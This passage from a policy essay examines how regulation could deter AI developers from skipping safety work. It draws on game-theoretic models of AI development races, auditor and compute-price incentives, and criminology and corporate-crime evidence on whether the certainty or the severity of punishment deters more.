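In the short race, detection hardly helps even when it is certain, because a developer that gets caught loses only that round's benefit, at most 2.4, and keeps its chance of a prize worth 150 per round. Han and colleagues also tried a penalty lasting several rounds. The results for short races were exactly the same, since the penalty still doesn't affect who wins the prize.

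In the long race, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so developers care about the market benefit, which detection takes away. A 50% chance of detection is enough to make them work safely at any level of risk. Real developers probably fall in between. They earn a lot from each new model, but some may also expect a decisive prize for being first to build a much more capable system.

Halving the prize also does very little. With a 60% risk of disaster, the prize would have to fall by about 96% before the safe strategy spread. A smaller prize reduces the gain from cutting corners, but it also reduces what a developer would lose in a disaster and what it would earn by working safely, so the choice stays the same.

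Taking the prize only from developers that cut corners works much better. The original model doesn't include a regulator that disqualifies an unsafe winner with some probability, but one is easy to add. At the same 60% risk, a 43% chance of disqualification would be enough if nobody else collected the forfeited prize, or 23% if it went to the other developer. Allowing launch only after good test results would have a similar effect if the regulator can tell who ran the tests.

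A large enough fine would also work. In the same example, the expected penalty over the whole race would have to be about 1,280. If the chance of punishment were 50%, the fine would have to be about 2,550, and if it were 10%, 12,800, which is more than the prize. These figures assume the developer can pay even after a disaster, which is doubtful for the reasons Shavell gave.

The two approaches also reinforce each other. Capping the prize does little on its own in this model, but halving the prize lowers the expected penalty needed from about 1,280 to 610.

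### Whose welfare the models count

The finding that regulation can do harm in the innovation zone relies on a narrow definition of social welfare, which Han and colleagues measure by the developers' average earnings. In an extension of the model, a disaster can also hurt the rival developer, which doesn't change the thresholds for the short race. But the model leaves out harm to everyone else, such as people whose data an AI system steals or who die in an accident.

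Welfare in the model also depends on how quickly developers earn their money. Two unsafe developers that avoid disaster earn 5,100 each over the whole race, the same as two safe ones. They earn more per round only because they finish in 67 rounds instead of 100. If society cares about the total and not the speed, the innovation zone disappears in this example, because any risk of disaster makes cutting corners worse.

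Speed has value, since an AI system that cures a disease a year earlier saves lives. But a rule that allows a one-in-three risk of disaster to finish a third sooner makes sense only if the disaster is a commercial setback for the developer. The model is therefore a stronger argument against over-regulation when the disaster is a failed product than when it is a catastrophe that affects the public.

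### Slowing careless developers and helping careful ones

If speed decides a short race, a penalty should work better when it slows the developer down. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a penalty of this kind, which safe developers can impose on unsafe ones. For example, a safe developer might report a rival's misconduct to the authorities or refuse to work with that rival. The punishment slows the unsafe developer in later rounds, but the effort of punishing also slows the safe one.

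Strong punishment helps even when it is very inefficient. Suppose that an unsafe developer with a speed of 1.5 loses three-quarters of that speed, and that the punisher, which started at a speed of 1, loses the same amount. The punisher then makes no progress, but the risk above which safe punishers tend to displace unsafe developers still falls from 78% to about 56%. If the punishment stops the unsafe developer completely, the threshold falls to 33%, so safe punishers tend to displace unsafe developers throughout the dilemma zone. Neither developer then finishes the race, but safe punishers still earn the usual 51 per round when they race each other.

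The paper calls this punishment, but the lost speed reduces the gain from unsafe shortcuts. A fine takes money from a developer that may already have won the race, whereas slowing a developer makes it less likely to win. A regulator could similarly suspend a training run or restrict a developer's access to compute after a violation. These measures still depend on detection, and the model assumes that developers can always see whether their rivals worked safely in the last round.

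Strong punishment has a drawback in the innovation zone, where the risk of disaster is so low that developers would earn more by moving fast. If punishment hurts the punisher little and the target severely, safe developers can take over even there. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

They also studied rewards, in which a safe developer helps another safe developer work faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, but slows its own work. In one of their examples, the helper loses 1.5 units of speed and the other developer gains 3. By their formula, such helpers then tend to displace unsafe developers when the risk is above 44%. However, a developer that accepts help without giving any always does better than the helper, so helpers remain rare.

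In the dilemma zone, punishment usually works at least as well as rewards, except when rewards are expensive but provide a much larger boost than they cost. In the innovation zone, rewards are better because they don't discourage developers from moving fast. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment is stronger when the risk is clearly high. That advice depends on counting only developers' earnings. If an unknown risk includes a public catastrophe, slowing down a few harmless projects may be a smaller mistake than failing to deter a dangerous one.

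### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator that can't tell how risky a technology is might prefer to punish only developers that break a promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added this option to the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before a race, each developer can offer to work safely, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A developer that commits and then cuts corners loses speed as a penalty, but one that refuses to commit can cut corners without penalty.

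A developer might commit voluntarily because some of its rivals act safely only if it has also committed. If it refuses, it keeps its freedom, but these rivals cut corners too, and it loses the benefit of careful competitors.

In the simulations, this arrangement usually produces the outcome the model treats as best. When the risk of disaster is low, most developers openly refuse to commit. At intermediate risk, most commit, keep their promises and punish those that don't. When the risk is high, most work safely without any commitment. If punishment is inefficient, some developers promise to work safely and then cut corners, so the system still needs an effective sanction.

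Han and colleagues got similar results when an institution, such as the European Union, imposed the punishment. They tried sanctions that reduced a cheater's speed by 1 and by 0.5. The larger sanction makes a developer with a speed of 1.5 slower than a safe rival, while the smaller one makes their speeds equal. The smaller sanction was less effective in the dilemma zone, but it caused less over-regulation when the institution applied it to every unsafe developer, whether or not the developer had made a promise.

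SB 53 similarly holds developers to promises that they are free to change, and some of Anthropic's promises now depend on what competitors do. The model gives a reason to think such promises can survive in a race if a developer that breaks them loses its lead. A fine of a few million dollars probably wouldn't erase that lead.

But the system depends on the threat that careful developers will become careless if their rivals refuse to commit. This threat is reasonable when a disaster would hurt only the developers. If a disaster would hurt the public, carrying out the threat increases the danger to people who have no say in the agreement.

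### Developers with many rivals

In these models, every developer is equally likely to race against every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when some developers compete with many rivals and others with only a few. They simulated networks of up to about 1,000 developers. Each developer races against its neighbours, adds up its earnings from all the races, and sometimes copies a neighbour that earns more.

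When all developers had four neighbours, the results were almost the same as before. When a few developers had many more connections than the rest, cutting corners became less common in short races across nearly all combinations of risk and speed. This reduces dangerous shortcuts in the dilemma zone but does not eliminate them.

The best-connected developers had the most influence. Cimpeanu and colleagues made some of them always work safely, starting with the best-connected. In short races, this greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone and caused only a gradual loss of speed in the innovation zone. In long races, making only the best-connected developer work safely was usually enough to make the whole population do so, even when, in the model, this was too much caution.

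"Unequal" here refers to the number of rivals each developer has, not to wealth or computing power, so the finding may not support focusing regulation on the largest companies. The effect also nearly vanished when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals. It therefore depends on developers with many rivals earning more in total, so that others copy them. The few frontier developers all compete with each other, so there may be none with far more rivals than the rest. They are also more likely to plan their strategy than to copy a rival.

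### The price of compute

Jensen and colleagues study a different policy, changing the price of compute. In their model, each developer decides how much compute to buy and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with three times the performance of its only rival wins 75% of the time. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone is harmed.

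Higher compute prices limit how far developers can push performance, but they also make safety work more expensive. Write S for the compute a developer spends on safety and P for the compute it spends on performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

S^α / P^(θβ)

Here α measures how quickly safety improves with compute, and β measures how quickly performance does. The last parameter, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

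Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that the odds start at nine to one, which is a 90% chance of safety. If θ is 2, the odds fall to about 6.4 to one, or 86%. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 10.7 to one, or 91%. In this example, whether more compute makes a system safer depends on θ.

Developers can also change how they divide their compute when the price changes. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find each developer's best response to the others and found that the same condition holds. When developers are identical, cheaper compute raises the risk of disaster if

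θ > α/β

If θ is below that ratio, cheaper compute reduces the risk. They checked this and their other claims for many parameter combinations but did not prove them.

So making compute scarce will make AI safer only if danger grows quickly enough with performance. Jensen and colleagues think a serious conflict between safety and performance is probably the more likely case, but they note that researchers know far less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does. The model covers prices, not caps, but a cap would raise a similar problem if it restricted the compute that developers use for safety tests. Ideally, a regulator would limit only the compute used for performance, but developers can use the same chips for safety and performance.

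A regulator could also charge developers different prices. It might subsidise a laggard to prevent one company from dominating the market. To test this, Jensen and colleagues made one of two developers twice as productive as the other at improving performance, then halved the price of compute for one of them.

When safety and performance conflict strongly, subsidising the laggard is worse for safety than subsidising the leader. Subsidising the laggard narrows the gap between the two developers, so a small improvement in performance is more likely to decide the race, and both have more reason to cut corners. If the leader gets the subsidy instead, it can spend more on safety without losing its lead. But when the conflict is very strong, the best policy is to subsidise neither.

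The choice of which developer to help can change when safety and performance conflict only a little. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, but a subsidy for the leader pressures the laggard to cut corners. If either developer could cause a disaster, whether or not it won, helping the laggard is safer. If only the winner could cause one, helping the leader is better in almost all cases.

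In this model, a very large subsidy to one developer always produces a high level of safety. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend its cheap compute on safety instead of performance. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because it intensifies the race without ending it. The result for very large subsidies assumes that developers care only about winning. A company that wants a more capable model for its own sake, or wants it sooner, might keep working on performance after its rivals had given up.

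Subsidising the more safety-conscious developer can also fail. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise a developer that thinks safety is difficult than one that thinks it is easy, provided that their beliefs are far enough apart. When their beliefs differ only somewhat, the subsidy can do more harm than good. If a developer is more cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise its less cautious rival. The subsidy makes the rival safer, and the cautious developer is less willing to sacrifice safety to keep up.

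These results are a problem for any regulator that wants to influence safety through compute policy, because choosing the right policy requires knowing how safety scales with compute, who could cause a disaster, and how far apart the developers are. A regulator can fine developers for skipping a required test without knowing any of this, as long as it can detect that they skipped it.

### Paying auditors to look

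Detection also depends on incentives, because inspectors have to make an effort to find violations. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) extends the race model to include private auditors, who each decide whether to invest in good tools and staff. Only auditors who invest have a chance of catching a developer that cuts corners.

Being caught has worse consequences for a developer in this model than in Han and colleagues' original model. The auditor or the government forces the developer to go slower than a safe rival, which makes the developer less likely to win the prize, though it might still catch up. Better detection can therefore deter shortcuts even in a short race.

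Good auditing is expensive. In the model, a good auditor loses 1 for each company it audits, while a poor auditor breaks even, so auditors don't invest in good auditing without government support. The government can't directly tell which auditors are good, and paying all of them the same amount doesn't change their incentives. If it pays 3 per company, good auditors make 2 and poor ones make 3, so poor auditors still earn 1 more.

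Paying auditors for each violation they catch can destroy the market for good audits. Developers in the model see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to cut corners, and they work safely if a good auditor would probably catch them. A good auditor then has no violations to catch, so it earns no reward and still loses 1. Bova calls such incentives adversarial.

Bova's alternative is to pay auditors unless the government finds evidence that they missed a violation they should have caught. Suppose this payment is also 3. A good auditor deters the shortcut and makes 2 after paying for good tools. A poor auditor doesn't deter it, so it risks losing the payment. If the government discovers half of the missed violations, the poor auditor makes an average of 1.5, so investing in good tools is worthwhile. If it discovers only one in five, the poor auditor makes an average of 2.4, so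 auditors go back to doing poor work.

Even with these vigilant incentives, therefore, the government still has to monitor developers itself. In the example, it has to discover more than a third of the missed violations or offer a larger payment. Bova also emphasises that it would need strong monitoring capacity. But it doesn't have to inspect every developer as closely as an auditor would, and it can learn about some missed violations later from incidents or whistleblowers.

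Bova finds that when the government doesn't know how risky AI is, private auditors strike a better balance between reducing risk and slowing down harmless projects than direct government regulation does. As in the other models, that balance depends on the assumed risk of disaster and the assumed speed advantage from cutting corners, both of which Bova notes are highly uncertain.

The benefits of paying auditors also depend on the number of AI companies. The main version of the model has 50 auditors and 50 companies. Reducing the auditors to about ten made no difference, but reducing the companies to about ten weakened the benefits. There are fewer frontier developers than that, so the benefits could be weaker still for the companies whose models pose the greatest risks.

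## What research on crime shows about certainty and severity

Becker's theory predicts that a risk-neutral offender responds equally to a doubled chance of punishment and a doubled penalty. Criminologists and economists have tested this on thieves, drug dealers and violent offenders since the 1960s, and the usual view now is that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity does.

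Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, found very substantial evidence that making punishment more certain deters crime and little evidence that making it harsher does, though they called their conclusions tentative. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed economics research, mostly from the previous 20 years, and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to the availability of attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. In a later review, Tyler (2024) ranks certainty as the strongest deterrent, followed by the speed of punishment and then its severity.

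The gain from crime is how much more it pays than legal work, so better legal jobs reduce that gain even if crime pays as much as before.

### Caught, convicted and sentenced

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, has done the most to establish the certainty principle, but he states it more narrowly than many people who cite him. He concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the legal consequences.

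The difference matters because p, the chance of punishment, is the product of several probabilities. Suppose a regulator has a 50% chance of noticing that a developer skipped a safety test, a 40% chance of then bringing a case, and a 50% chance of winning it. The chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Doubling any one of the three would double p, and in Becker's theory it wouldn't matter which.

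Nearly all the evidence that certainty deters crime concerns the chance of getting caught. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's 2013 review, reports no evidence that a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment strengthens deterrence. Convictions may still matter, since people would presumably stop fearing arrest if nobody were ever convicted. But the research supports hiring more inspectors much more clearly than hiring more prosecutors.

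### More police

For a long time, researchers couldn't show that police reduce crime. A 1988 survey found that in 18 of 22 papers, places with more police had either more crime or about the same amount. This is probably because cities with a lot of crime hire more police, which hides any effect the police have.

Errors in crime statistics can also make certainty appear to deter crime when it has no effect. Suppose courts send 100 people to prison in a year with 1,000 recorded crimes, so the measured certainty of prison is 10%. The next year, victims report a larger share of crimes and the police record 1,250, but nothing else changes. Crime appears to have risen by 25%, and measured certainty falls to 8%. A researcher could easily conclude that lower certainty caused the extra crime.

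Natural experiments avoid some of these problems because something unrelated to crime changes the number of police. In July 1994, terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, killing 85 people. A week later, the government gave every Jewish and Muslim institution in the country 24-hour police protection. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, used this change to study car theft on 876 city blocks, 37 of which contained a protected building. They chose car theft partly because insurers require a police report, so victims report 87% of car thefts, compared with 29% of all crimes.

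After the police arrived, car thefts on the protected blocks fell by 75% compared with those more than two blocks away. Arrests can't easily explain this, because locking up thieves should reduce theft everywhere, not only where police are stationed. But Di Tella and Schargrodsky found no reduction even one block away.

The thieves may have moved to other blocks. Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, reanalysed the same data and separated the 557 unprotected blocks within three blocks of a protected building from the 279 that were further away. Thefts rose on the nearby blocks relative to the protected ones, but crime rates on the protected and distant blocks were indistinguishable. The government also restricted parking outside the protected buildings, so there may have been fewer cars to steal. In one of the neighbourhoods, it reassigned over a third of the roughly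 200 officers to guard duty.

The original estimate was a reduction of about 0.08 thefts a month on each protected block, or about three a month across all 37. If thieves had moved all three to the 557 nearby blocks, each of those blocks would have had about one extra theft every 15 years. Any larger increase there must have had another cause, such as fewer patrols. Donohue and colleagues conclude that the data don't allow a firm answer, which seems right.

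Studies outside Buenos Aires also found that crime fell when police presence rose. During four terror alerts in Washington, D.C., in 2002 and 2003, police presence around the National Mall rose by roughly 50%, and crime fell significantly. In a randomized experiment in Minneapolis, researchers doubled police patrols in some small, high-crime areas, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Seven of nine similar evaluations that Nagin describes also found significant reductions, with no sign that much of the crime had moved to the surrounding streets. In some of them, crime fell on those streets too.

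In a separate study of US cities from 1960 to 2010, Chalfin and McCrary estimated that 10% more police reduces crime by about 5%, with crimes weighted by the harm they cause. They corrected for errors in the official counts of police officers, which they think distorted earlier estimates.

Nagin thinks police deter mostly by being present, as guards, and much less by catching people afterwards. Studies found that responding faster to emergency calls did not help police catch offenders, because most people call well after the crime. Nagin also doubts that better investigations raise the risk of capture by much.

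After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. A safety shortcut is more like fraud than robbery because people outside the company can't see it. To deter shortcuts the way police deter robbery, a guard would need to be inside the company while it tests its models.

### Longer sentences

The best-known test of severity is California's three-strikes law, under which a third serious conviction can bring a sentence of 25 years to life. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, compared offenders who had two strikes with offenders who had one strike and had stood trial for a second, but were convicted of a lesser offence that didn't count. The groups were similar in age, race and time in prison, but only the people with two strikes faced the very long sentence for their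 next serious crime.

After release, the group with two strikes had 17% to 20% fewer felony arrests. The threat of a severe sentence therefore did deter crime, but the state had to imprison people for decades to make that threat credible. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that this probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

Three-strikes laws may also have made some crimes worse. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, found that these laws were associated with 10% to 12% more homicides in the short run and 23% to 29% more in the long run. They think that a few criminals who feared the longer sentence killed victims and witnesses to avoid being identified. It is hard to establish cause and effect from differences between states, and an increase of almost 30% seems large for something only a few criminals would do. But Stigler had the same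 worry, that someone already facing the maximum penalty has nothing more to lose. An AI developer that faces a ruinous fine for skipping a test could similarly delete the logs to avoid being caught.

A study of an Italian pardon produced a larger estimate. The government released prisoners early but suspended the rest of their sentences, so anyone who reoffended faced the remaining time on top of the new sentence. The economists Drago, Galbiati and Vertova compared released prisoners with different amounts of time left. According to a review published by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, they found that a 10% longer prospective sentence led to 7.4% fewer convictions.

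The review suggests another explanation. Of two people with the same original sentence, the one with less time left had already spent longer in an overcrowded Italian prison. He may have reoffended more because prison had made him worse, not because he had less to fear.

Other studies found that severity had little or no effect. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records, but researchers found no reduction in gun homicides. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when an offender turns 18 and moves to the adult courts, yet offending barely changes at that age. In a US survey, young men put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Teenagers are notoriously bad at thinking ahead, so these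 age-based results may be weak evidence of how a company with a legal department would respond to penalties.

Nagin reconciles the findings by arguing that additional punishment has diminishing returns. The first weeks in prison deter a lot, but adding five years to a twenty-year sentence deters very little. One of his main examples is a randomized trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines. The threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay, and the researchers called this "the miracle of the cells." The punishment was mild but almost certain. Nagin points out that it also had to be unpleasant, because a trivial consequence deters nobody even when it is certain.

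Hawaii's HOPE programme applied a similar idea to people on probation, who could expect a short stay in jail soon after each violation. The early results were impressive, but a later trial at several other sites found weaker effects. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police gathered youth gangs and warned them that any serious violence would lead to punishment of the whole gang by every legal means. Other cities copied this approach, and in High Point, North Carolina, large initial estimates of its effect were also followed by much smaller ones. A regulator that tries swift and certain penalties on AI developers should expect effects closer to those found in the later studies.

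### Evidence in favour of severity

These studies don't compare equal changes in certainty and severity, because nobody knows how much 10% more police raises the chance of arrest. Taken at face value, the estimates show a larger effect for severity in some cases. The Italian study implies that a 10% longer sentence reduces reoffending by 7.4%. By comparison, 10% more police reduces crime by about 5% in US cities and, according to a Cato Institute brief, by around 3.5% in the studies of police deployments after terrorist attacks in Buenos Aires and London. This comparison is also unfair, because the estimates cover different offenders and crimes. But it shows that the evidence for certainty is stronger mainly in that more studies find an effect, and find it more reliably.

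Laboratory experiments can compare equal changes in the certainty and severity of punishment. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, asked 139 students at the University of Queensland to make 30 decisions about whether to comply with a regulation. Complying had a fixed cost, while violating was free unless an inspection took place, in which case the student paid a fine. One of the 30 decisions, chosen at random, counted for real money, and students received an average of 30 Australian dollars.

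Friesen varied the chance of inspection and the fine while keeping the expected fine constant. Suppose complying costs $5 and the expected fine is $4, so violating is cheaper on average. The fine could be $5 with an 80% chance of inspection or $16 with a 25% chance. A risk-neutral student would violate in both cases. A student who dislikes risk might violate in the first case but comply in the second to avoid the risk of a $16 fine.

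When violating was profitable on average, students complied more if the fine was large and unlikely than if it was small and likely. Raising the chance of inspection by one percentage point, while lowering the fine to keep the expected penalty the same, reduced the probability of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point. Becker's theory predicts this for people who dislike risk, as 83% of the students did in a separate set of lottery choices. When violating was unprofitable on average, trading severity for certainty usually made no difference to compliance.

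The result varied across the ten direct comparisons in the profitable cases. Six favoured severity, two showed no significant change and two favoured certainty. Some students made obvious mistakes. In one early round when inspection was certain, 24% chose the option that was sure to earn them less. But the main finding held when Friesen looked only at the 90 students who made no errors.

Block and Gerety had earlier run the same test on students and prisoners. Students responded more to higher fines, while prisoners responded more to a higher chance of detection. Friesen argues that students are the better guide to regulatory offences, because many of them will become the managers who decide whether to comply. That is plausible, but a first-year student risking $16 of someone else's money is in a very different position from a chief executive whose rival is about to launch.

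The experiment also left out much of what might make certainty matter in real life. The students knew the exact chance of inspection and the exact size of the fine, they paid any fine immediately, and nobody they knew would find out. It is therefore a good test of Becker's theory but a weaker one of how companies behave.

Mendes and McDonald, in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, think researchers have been testing deterrence theory incorrectly. If the chance of arrest is 40%, the chance of conviction after arrest is 50% and the average sentence is ten years, the expected sentence for an offender is two years in prison. The three numbers multiply, so if any of them is zero, there is no threat. But many researchers used statistical models that add separate effects for arrest, conviction and sentence length. Such models are used to test whether longer sentences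 have an effect regardless of whether anyone gets caught, which deterrence theory never predicted.

Mendes and McDonald reviewed 39 analyses in 33 published studies. Severity almost never appeared to matter in analyses that added the effects of certainty and severity, but it usually did in those that multiplied them. This pattern held in 28 of the studies. Mendes and McDonald then reanalysed a dataset in which earlier researchers had found no effect of severity, and they found one.

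Certainty and severity can't be fully separated. Paternoster and Iovanni discuss a related idea from earlier researchers, that severity deters only when punishment is likely enough to make the threat credible. If a regulator is very unlikely to discover skipped tests, raising the fine from $1 million to $1 billion may have no deterrent effect.

But multiplying the effects also has a weakness. In the simplest version, the expected punishment is the total prison time served divided by the number of recorded offences. The crime rate is also calculated from recorded offences, so errors in counting them can create a false link between more punishment and less crime, as in the earlier example. The argument also doesn't refute Nagin, because severity can be essential, since a penalty of zero deters nobody, even if lengthening an already long sentence has little effect.

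### Why certainty might matter more

One explanation is impatience. To someone who values each year 15% less than the year before, a 20-year prison sentence is only about 20% worse than a 10-year sentence, because the second decade is so far away. Doubling the chance of a 10-year sentence, however, makes the expected punishment twice as bad.

This explanation doesn't apply to fines in the same way. If two fines are due on the same date and the company can afford either, a $2 billion fine is twice as bad as a $1 billion fine, however impatient the company is. Most of the evidence for diminishing returns comes from prison sentences, so it may understate the effect of larger fines. Delay weakens a fine, but it doesn't necessarily weaken a prison sentence, because, as Nagin notes, an offender might prefer to get the sentence over with.

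Another explanation is that criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes, as the National Institute of Justice writes. Burglars may not hear that a legislature has doubled the sentence for burglary, but they will notice a police officer outside the house.

People's beliefs about the chance of getting caught matter more than the true chance. According to Tyler, studies that ask people about the perceived risk usually find that those who think they will get caught are less likely to offend. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a science website's summary of Chalfin and McCrary's review, repeats a suggestion by Durlauf and Nagin that people overestimate the likelihood of rare events. When the perceived chance of detection is very low, a slight increase could therefore have a large effect, which might explain why a few more patrols sometimes work so well.

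The explanation most relevant to companies is that getting caught does harm even without a legal penalty. A person who is arrested can lose friends, a job and social standing, whatever the sentence. Nagin thinks these losses may far outweigh the legal penalty and depend more on certainty than on severity.

Suppose a developer that takes a shortcut has a 10% chance of being caught, in which case it would pay a $1 billion fine and lose $3 billion in business when customers heard about it. The expected cost is $400 million. Doubling the fine raises it to $500 million, but doubling the chance of getting caught raises it to $800 million. Certainty deters more here even if the developer is risk-neutral, because a larger fine increases only part of the loss. If customers leave as soon as they hear about the shortcut, the developer loses the $3 billion even if the regulator never wins in court. This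 would fit Nagin's finding that apprehension deters, rather than conviction.

Informal penalties can lose their effect, however. Mapping Ignorance also mentions that repeat offenders have already suffered the harm of being known as criminals. A developer with a long public record of safety incidents might lose few customers over one more, and then the fine would have to provide more of the deterrence. The same is true if customers don't care. Someone who uses an AI model to write code may not switch to a worse one because the developer skipped a biosecurity test.

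### Frontier developers as offenders

Several reasons why severe penalties fail to deter ordinary criminals apply less to AI companies. The companies' lawyers know the maximum fine. The companies plan years ahead, at least when they build data centres, and a fine isn't discounted for being far in the future, as the last decade of a prison sentence is. If their managers dislike risk as much as the students in Friesen's experiment did, a rare but very large fine could deter them more than frequent small ones.

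Friesen found that effect when violating was profitable on average, as it probably is for a developer that could gain several weeks' lead and faces only a few million dollars in fines. But the larger fine has to be big enough to frighten the company. Nagin's point about the cells also applies, because regular inspections won't deter shortcuts if the worst outcome is a minor expense.

A company can also know the law without knowing how likely it is to get caught. The students could read the chance of inspection on their screens, but a developer has to guess it. When a law has hardly ever been used, that guess may depend more on the company's culture than on any data. A regulator can influence the guess by publicising its inspections. It could also tell each company directly what it will check and what will happen if it finds a violation, as the Boston police did with the gangs. With so few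 companies, this would take only a handful of meetings.

Companies also differ from burglars because no single person weighs the costs and benefits. An engineer may shorten a test because a manager has set a launch date that an executive promised to investors. A larger fine falls mainly on shareholders, and the engineer may never think about it. A higher chance of detection affects everyone involved, because an investigation report could name any of them. This is a reason to expect certainty to matter inside a company even if severity matters more to its board.

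Making punishment more certain or more severe doesn't help with a violation that the company itself hasn't noticed, as in the first weeks after the Australian Medicare breach. The crime research is of little use here because it is about people who choose to offend.

Shortcuts might also move to work that isn't inspected, as car thefts may have moved to other streets in Buenos Aires. Cars were parked on almost every street there, so a thief who saw a police officer could easily find another target. Similarly, if inspectors check the tests before public release, a developer under pressure to launch can spend less time securing its experiments or use a new model internally before testing it. The police patrols that didn't seem to push crime elsewhere were in small areas with unusually high crime, where the next street may have offered fewer opportunities. It would be risky to expect the same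 result at a company whose deadline hasn't changed.

Investigating afterwards may work better with developers than with burglars. Nagin's doubts about rapid response come from cases in which the offender has already fled. A frontier developer can't flee, and its systems record much of what its staff and models do. If the law requires it to keep those records, an investigator who arrives six months later may still find out which tests the developer skipped.

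The cost of detection also differs between street crime and AI development. Guarding 37 blocks in Buenos Aires day and night prevented perhaps three car thefts a month, far too few to justify the expense if preventing theft had been the purpose. Becker's case for high fines depended on detection being expensive. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a government could afford to station inspectors permanently at all of them. It would be harder to find inspectors who can recognise an inadequate safety test.

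## What fines and inspections do to companies

Researchers know much less about punishing companies than about punishing thieves. The US has no national count of corporate crime, and the agencies that fund criminology have mostly paid for research on street crime. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) was the first systematic attempt to bring the existing studies together.

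Simpson and colleagues searched 41 databases and websites for research on pollution, fraud, price-fixing, unsafe workplaces and similar offences by companies or by employees acting for them. They ended up with 106 studies and combined them in a meta-analysis, which converts the studies' results to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

### Laws, sanctions, inspections and combinations

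The review groups government actions into several treatments. "Law" means a new or changed statute. "Punitive sanctions" are fines, prosecutions and jail, or the threat of them. "Regulatory policy" covers inspections and the inspecting agency's staff and budget. "Multiple treatments" are combinations of these that a study measured together. The review had too few studies of warning letters and other mild measures to report a result.

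These groups don't match certainty and severity exactly. Inspections mainly raise the chance of detection, but punitive sanctions include both the likelihood of prosecution and the size of the fine.

The table shows the average effects on companies in studies that compared different companies at one time. A positive number means less offending.

| Treatment | Measure | Studies | Average effect | Statistically significant? |
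|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.02 | Marginally |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.20 | No |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | No |
| Regulatory policy | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | No |
| Multiple treatments | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | Yes |

Simpson and colleagues also calculated averages for individual managers, for whole regions and for studies that followed offenders over time. Of 25 averages in total, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Two of those were for regulatory policy and two for multiple treatments, and none were for new laws or punitive sanctions.

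Combinations of treatments had the most consistent effect, but it was small. The correlation was 0.11, so differences in treatment account for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

Studies of regulatory policy that compared groups of companies found a large effect, while those that measured correlations found a slight effect in the opposite direction. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation might make companies defiant. But regulators inspect the worst companies more often, which can hide the effect of inspections, just as extra hiring by high-crime cities hid the effect of police.

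Most of the averages come from fewer than ten studies, and few of those studies used methods that could establish cause. In the comparisons the review could make, older studies and studies without experiments or statistical controls found stronger deterrence, which suggests the true effects are smaller than the averages. Official records create a bias the other way because they include only the violations that somebody discovered. If a regulator doubles its inspections, it may record more violations even though companies are committing fewer.

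In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) repeated the review with 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single treatment that significantly deterred companies, but the result varied with the type of study. Combining treatments again worked consistently for both companies and individuals. They recommend regular inspections combined with cooperation or education, though they expect a mixture of measures to work best. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, rates its confidence in this review as "low" and in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues as "high".

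A later handbook chapter, also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), is more positive about fines. It finds some evidence that very high fines improve compliance in the short term. It also concludes that simply passing new laws is ineffective.

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, considered the 2016 conclusions credible within the limits of the data. He isn't a neutral judge, since the paper that reached them likened its recommendation to a strategy he had long promoted. His *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) stressed the role of inspections and of having many different sanctions and remedies available. He also noted that the conclusions leave open which mixture to use and how to combine punishment with persuasion.

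Braithwaite disagreed with Schell-Busey and colleagues mainly about what to measure. They wanted more consistent measures of corporate crime, but he argued that policymakers care less about violations than about deaths, injuries and financial crises. A regulator that counted only AI developers' violations could look successful because developers filed their reports on time, even if the number of dangerous incidents stayed the same.

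### One fine and its effect on other companies

Single studies with good data can show more than these averages. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills that had to measure their water pollution and report it every month. The records therefore include violations that no inspector discovered, which is rare in research on crime.

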